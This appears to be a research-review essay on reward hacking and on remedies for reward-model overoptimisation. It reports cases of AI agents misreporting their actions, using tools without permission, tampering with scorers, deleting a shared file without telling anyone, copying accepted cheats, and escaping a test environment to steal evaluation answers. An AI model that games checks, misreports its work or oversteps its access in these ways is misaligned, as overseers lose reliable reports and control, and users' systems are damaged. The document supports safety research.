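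Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor in two areas: it was more deceptive, sometimes misreporting which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using external tools and services when doing so might be unsafe.

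Tests stopped this release, whereas in 2025 OpenAI had released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. The case also shows that an update can make a model more capable but less well aligned.

This case doesn't show that a reward was responsible. A reward for finished tasks could plausibly produce both faults, since stopping to ask permission delays the result, and a confident report may satisfy an assessor that can't check what happened. But Jain's published remarks don't identify a cause in training, and other changes, such as new data or greater ability to use tools, could have contributed. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) also mentions that OpenAI agents accessed US and Australian government websites in unintended ways, but the published reports don't link those incidents to GPT-6.1 Astra.

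Users report similar problems with deployed agents. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* contains 3,607 incidents from public posts. An LLM classifier labelled 43% of them as overeagerness, 9% as sycophancy and 6% as reward hacking, with some incidents given more than one label. It rated 3% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified these reports, and people are more likely to post about failures than about uneventful sessions. We also don't know how many sessions the reports came from, so we can't calculate how common the problems are.

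### Cheating rates in late 2026

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs on ordinary agentic tasks in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report this.

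Some of the results, from Gray Swan, Faisal and InternetUA, were:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

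OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest cheating rates. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, had the lowest rate. Making models more capable therefore doesn't inevitably make them cheat often. Rates for Google's models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so knowing who developed a model isn't a reliable way to predict its rate.

Small differences near the top may not mean much. If a model cheated in only one of the 25 scenarios, its average would be 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs there and about 4% if it cheated in all of them. A user whose work resembles that scenario would see far more cheating than the average suggests.

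A low rate of cheating on ordinary tasks may also not carry over to harder ones. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from four developers on tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a check or altering the function that scores the work. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. The paper suggests that current safety training suppresses cheating only while the model can still find an honest solution. It also reports that the model's written reasoning explicitly justified the cheat in 72% of cheating episodes, which suggests that models often treat cheating as a legitimate way to solve the problem.

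Cheating on the same benchmark also depended heavily on opportunity. Without any further training of the models, simple changes that made the environments harder to exploit reduced cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 88%. This implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%, which is roughly the difference between a middling and an excellent score.

Seeing what other agents do can have an even larger effect. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. When agents heard that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and had no earlier submissions to look at, 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did.

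The effect also carried over to new problems. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a different problem that had no earlier submissions to copy, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. A cheating rate therefore depends partly on the test situation, and a model that rarely cheats alone may cheat often in a team.

Models have also cheated in more dangerous tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, that all five cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

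Reinforcement learning is a plausible source of this behaviour, and NIST, the US standards agency, warns that poorly designed training tasks can lead to it. Even if the immediate situation determines when a model cheats, it may have learned during training that cheating works.

But we can't tell from the cheating rates alone how much of the difference between models comes from their rewards, because the models also differ in size, ability and training data. Some developers may have trained more heavily against behaviour of the kind that Gray Swan tests, and some models may be better at recognising a test. Wen and colleagues could isolate the effect of the reward by replacing it with true correctness, but their models were far smaller than the ones people now use as agents.

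## Which remedies have narrowed the gap?

Several remedies delay the decline or make it smaller, but none prevents it in every test. The best evidence is for rewards that check correctness directly, which is possible only for some tasks. Refitting the reward model as the policy changes also produced large gains, and so did ensembles of reward models, except where their members made the same mistakes. In the main experiments on learned rewards, researchers measured the results with a larger reward model or an LLM judge and did not ask people whether the trained models were more helpful, honest or safe.

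### Keeping the reward model accurate as the policy changes

A reward model usually learns from the starting policy's responses, then scores responses from a policy that training has changed. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat overoptimisation as a result of this shift. They show that even unlimited preference data wouldn't solve the problem if the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, because the best fit to the old responses usually isn't the best fit to the new ones.

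People could compare new responses, but that is slow and expensive. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to generate:

1. For a given prompt, the chance that the starting policy π₀ produces responses a and b, and that a rater then prefers a, is π₀(a) · π₀(b) · P(a preferred to b). For the current policy π, it is π(a) · π(b) · P(a preferred to b).
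2. Divide the current policy's figure by the starting policy's. The rater's preference between two given responses doesn't depend on which policy wrote them, so that factor cancels and leaves the importance weight:

   w = [π(a) / π₀(a)] · [π(b) / π₀(b)]

3. Multiply the pair's loss by w, and refit the reward model on all the old pairs.

If training has made response a three times as probable and response b twice as probable, the pair counts six times. With enough data, the weighted average loss over the old pairs equals the ordinary average over pairs from the current policy.

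In practice, the exact weights vary so much that a few pairs could dominate the fit, because each ratio is a product over all the tokens in a response. The researchers therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001. A pair that has become 22,000 times less probable then counts only 1% less than one whose probability hasn't changed.

They trained each policy in up to three stages, refitting the reward model between stages. They also moved the reference point for the KL penalty to the latest policy, since the refitted reward model should be most accurate there. A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled the training data and then compared the policies' responses with reference responses:

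| Policy and task | Win rate with an ordinary reward model | Win rate with the corrected one |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, short chat | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, short chat | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains on summaries are large, but only the Pythia 1B summary result is an average over several runs. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

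Most of the improvement may not come from the weights. In a separate set of single runs, ordinary PPO reached 59.6%. Moving the KL reference point without refitting the reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. These runs don't include one with a refitted reward model and equal weights, so they can't show how much such mild reweighting adds. The method also requires the starting policy's probability for every response, which developers may not have if the responses came from other models.

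*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that feeds the policy's last-layer activations for each response into a small module added to the reward model. After each policy update, R2M trains only this module and the layer that outputs the score, using the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as the preferred and rejected responses. An extra loss term pushes apart the scores of responses to the same prompt, so the policy still gets a clear signal when its responses become similar.

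With Llama 3 8B as the policy, R2M achieved a length-controlled win rate of 34.5% on AlpacaEval, compared with 28.4% for the same reinforcement learning method with a fixed reward model. Updating only the scoring layer gave 31.0%. Replacing the activations with random noise lowered the win rate to 25.4%, so the activations evidently contain useful information. The win rate on summaries rose from 75.3% to 81.6%.

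However, R2M's training labels come from the reward model's own scores. If the reward model gives a flattering answer the highest score, the update teaches it to prefer that answer more strongly. The reward model's accuracy on a separate preference dataset rose from 72% to between 77% and 79%, so the updates did more than reinforce its mistakes. But an LLM judge scored the chat responses and could share some of those mistakes. Neither R2M nor reweighting collects new evidence about what people want.

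### Combining several reward models

A developer can also train several reward models and distrust a high score when they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine the scores r₁ to r_k:

- the mean score
- the lowest score, which they call worst-case optimisation
- the mean − λ · the variance of the scores, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimisation

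Suppose five reward models all give answer A a 2, while answer B gets a 1 from four of them and a 9 from the fifth. B has the higher mean, 2.6 to 2, but A has the higher minimum, 2 to 1. A also wins if the variance, multiplied by λ = 0.5, is subtracted from the mean, because B's variance of 10.24 reduces its score to about −2.5. Using the lowest score avoids overrating an answer if at least one reward model doesn't overrate it, but it can also reject a good answer that one reward model underrates.

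Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters and a policy with 1.4 billion. They trained five proxy reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed. With best-of-N sampling up to N = 12,500, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. The gold score did not decline with the two cautious methods, but averaging the proxies' scores still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

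With PPO, the cautious methods alone reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it with almost no loss of performance. With a single reward model, the penalty's weight had to be 0.2, which substantially lowered the final gold score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, examined whether the members of an ensemble make different mistakes. At each of three sizes, they pre-trained five T5 language models with different random seeds. For each task, they fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model, producing 25 reward models per size. The largest reward models were about 71% accurate on held-out summary comparisons, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. Yet two reward models with different pre-training seeds scored different summaries highest out of 16 more than half the time.

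Reward models with the same pre-training made many of the same errors and tended to overrate the same responses. Ensembles whose members differed in pre-training therefore worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, though both did better than a single reward model. The evaluation used a larger reward model and a separate LLM judge.

Even the more varied ensembles didn't stop some kinds of reward hacking. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual consistency and too long when it was for general quality. Policies trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats. All the reward models had learned from the same preference data, so they could pick up the same misleading patterns.

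The arithmetic of averaging shows how much shared errors matter. If each of n reward models has an error with variance v, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

v · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If the reward models' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), averaging five models reduces the error variance by 80%. If ρ is 0.44, the earlier estimate for frontier judges, five models reduce it by 45%, and even a thousand would reduce it by only 56%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result: as an ensemble grows, the trained policy's performance approaches what training on the true reward would achieve, provided the errors are unbiased. If the reward models share errors, the reward hacking persists.

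The lowest score can also be misleading because preference data doesn't fix the overall level of a reward model's scores. If one reward model scores every response to a prompt much higher than another does, the lowest score always comes from the other. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding a small penalty during training that keeps the scores for each pair of responses centred near zero.

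Ensembles take more memory and compute than a single reward model, so researchers have looked for lighter versions. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts several scoring layers on one shared model and uses the lowest score, although Eisenstein and colleagues had found that using the lowest score worked worse than the alternatives. Sharing one model saves memory but makes shared errors more likely. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes estimating uncertainty without an ensemble.

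### Replacing the KL penalty

KL divergence grows slowly when a policy starts producing responses that were once very rare. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend chi-squared divergence instead:

χ² = average of [π(y)/π₀(y) − 1] over the trained policy's responses

In the earlier example of a policy that learns to give only responses with a one-in-1,000 quirk, the KL divergence is about 7 but χ² is 999. The limit on how far the reward model can overrate the policy scales with the coverage coefficient C = √(1 + χ²), so a penalty on √χ² grows about as fast as that limit.

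Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r over the starting policy's behaviour. They say nothing about how far the two rewards may differ elsewhere, except that the trained policy can't do anything to which the starting policy gives zero probability. They then prove that

gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)] / r

Both gains are in standard deviations of the respective reward under the starting policy. When r is 0.9 and the proxy reward rises by 1, a χ² of 4 means the true reward must rise by at least 0.14. With a χ² of 9, the lower limit is −0.34, so the true reward could have fallen. A developer could in principle use this formula to decide when to stop, but would need some measurements of the true reward to find r.

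The benefit for language models was small. The researchers used a large reward model as the true reward and trained a policy on a smaller one. The starting policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The trained policy scored 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best chi-squared penalty. The difference of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between the KL runs, although the chi-squared results varied less.

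The gains were larger in simulations with many steps, where Laidlaw and colleagues also changed what the penalty compares. Their penalty compares how often two policies reach each situation and take each action there, while a standard penalty compares the actions the policies would choose in the same situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, slightly smaller insulin doses at each step eventually led to dangerous glucose levels. Training with a KL penalty on actions didn't improve on the starting policy, which scored −72.6. With a chi-squared penalty on situations and actions, the trained policy scored −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. The two comparisons are equivalent for single replies from a chatbot, so this advantage might matter more for agents that take many steps.

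Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, combine this approach with pessimism. They train the policy to do well on the worst true reward that would still have correlation r with the proxy. If x is the proxy gain, their guarantee is

gain in true reward ≥ r · x − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − x²)

In the example where χ² is 4, this raises the guaranteed gain only from 0.142 to 0.145. In five test environments, including a small RLHF task, their policies did better than Laidlaw and colleagues' method on worst-case reward. This is weak evidence of a practical advantage, because worst-case reward is what they had optimised. They describe their results on the true reward only as competitive. In the RLHF task, an ensemble improved the true reward only slightly. The true reward there was again a language model, with 8 billion parameters.

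Liu and colleagues also point out that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty's strength by looking at the true reward. Developers can't do this in practice, so the published results may be better than those developers would get.

### Checking the answer directly

When a program can reliably check answers, training doesn't need a learned reward. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment, training with checked answers raised maths accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points. Correctness is a real alignment outcome, although a narrow one.

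Tests used as a reward have to be thorough. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded programs for passing only two easy tests, correctness barely changed. Extra tests help only if the model being trained can't tamper with them.

Even a complete set of tests doesn't show whether the model's explanation is honest, whether other programmers can maintain its code, or whether the model had permission for every step it took. Developers still need people or a trained model to judge these qualities and to assess responses to requests with no checkable answer. Reference answers can make an LLM judge more accurate, but the references can be wrong.

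### Choosing a better assessor before training

Developers can also try to find a reward model's weaknesses before they use it, and a common suggestion is to test it on responses from the policy they intend to train. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, this didn't consistently make accuracy a better predictor of the outcome. The Spearman correlation between the two rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N. The test is still worthwhile because developers need the policy's own responses to measure reward variance for that policy.

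Accuracy also became a worse predictor of PPO results as the researchers replaced more of the test prompts with reworded ones. A developer should therefore test with prompts like those in the training run.

Scoring several responses to each prompt improves the test modestly. When the total number of responses was fixed, Wen and colleagues generally got better predictions from more responses per prompt than from more prompts. But ranking five responses takes more comparisons than ranking two. When the number of comparisons was fixed instead, extra responses per prompt improved predictions for best-of-N, with quickly diminishing returns, and made no clear difference for PPO.

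Accuracy can also help to show what kind of errors a reward model makes. If the errors are pure noise, and both they and the true reward follow normal distributions, Wen and colleagues' equations imply that

share of the score gain that is real = sin²(π · (accuracy − ½))

Here π is the number 3.14. If a reward model has 80% accuracy, about 65% of any increase in its score should be real, and if it has 90% accuracy, about 90% should be. If people's ratings of the selected responses improve much less than this, the errors are probably systematic, and the policy may be able to exploit them. In the researchers' experiments, some reward models clearly deviated from the predicted relationship.

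Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer a way to estimate the effect of training before it begins. They use the same formula for the ideal policy as DPO, which multiplies the starting policy's probability for each response by exp(r/β) / Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting policy's responses. A developer can sample responses from the starting policy, score them with both the reward model and an independent measure, and average the independent scores with each response weighted by its multiplier. The difference between this weighted average and the unweighted one estimates how much the independent measure would change under the ideal policy.

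Suppose the starting policy gives two kinds of answer equally often. The reward model scores them 0 and 1.1, and an independent measure scores them 0.6 and 0.4. If β is 1, the multipliers are 0.5 and 1.5, so the average of the independent measure would fall from 0.50 to 0.45. The developer could then reject the reward model without training a policy. But the method can't detect problems with responses too rare to appear in the sample. It also predicts the results of an ideal policy, which actual training may not reach. In the researchers' tests, best-of-N came close to the ideal trade-off between reward and KL divergence, but PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short.

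Developers can also report a reward model's accuracy in its weakest category, as Frick and colleagues' results suggest. They can follow Malik and colleagues' advice to adopt a good training recipe instead of a finished reward model. The evidence for both comes from small experiments, and only the first was tested against people's votes.

### Keeping some checks out of training

An independent check can reveal a decline that the training score does not show. Eisenstein and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained the policy on one and used the other only for measurement. Both scores rose, but they diverged as the policy moved further from its starting point.

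This check takes little work, but it can detect only errors that the two reward models don't share. Both came from base models with the same pre-training data, so Eisenstein and colleagues think the gap may understate the reward hacking. It is more informative to use a different kind of check, such as having experts look up sources, running a program to test the answers, or having people read records of what an agent did.

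A check is no longer useful for measuring policies once they are trained on it. Laidlaw and colleagues usually trained one policy directly on the true reward to show the best possible result. They didn't do this for RLHF because they found that, with enough optimisation, a policy could exploit the large reward model that stood in for the true reward.

Repeated selection has a similar effect, even if the check never enters the training algorithm. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model that are all equally good, and scores each with a check whose random error has a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest-scoring version will appear 3.7 points better than it is, but it would have no advantage on a new check. With 100 versions, it will appear 5 points better.

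Systematic errors make this worse, because choosing the best of 20 models is best-of-N sampling applied to models instead of responses. If the check overrates confident answers, the developer will tend to release the most confident model. The same thing happens more slowly when a developer revises the training data after each failed check until the model passes.

A developer can limit the damage by using one set of checks to choose between versions and another, with new prompts and different raters, to decide on release. Keeping test items private, as Gray Swan does, stops other developers from training on them. But a check that can block a release is useful only if developers act on failures, and each time they retrain in response, they make the check less independent. They therefore need to keep writing new checks, and the most independent ones take the most time from experts.
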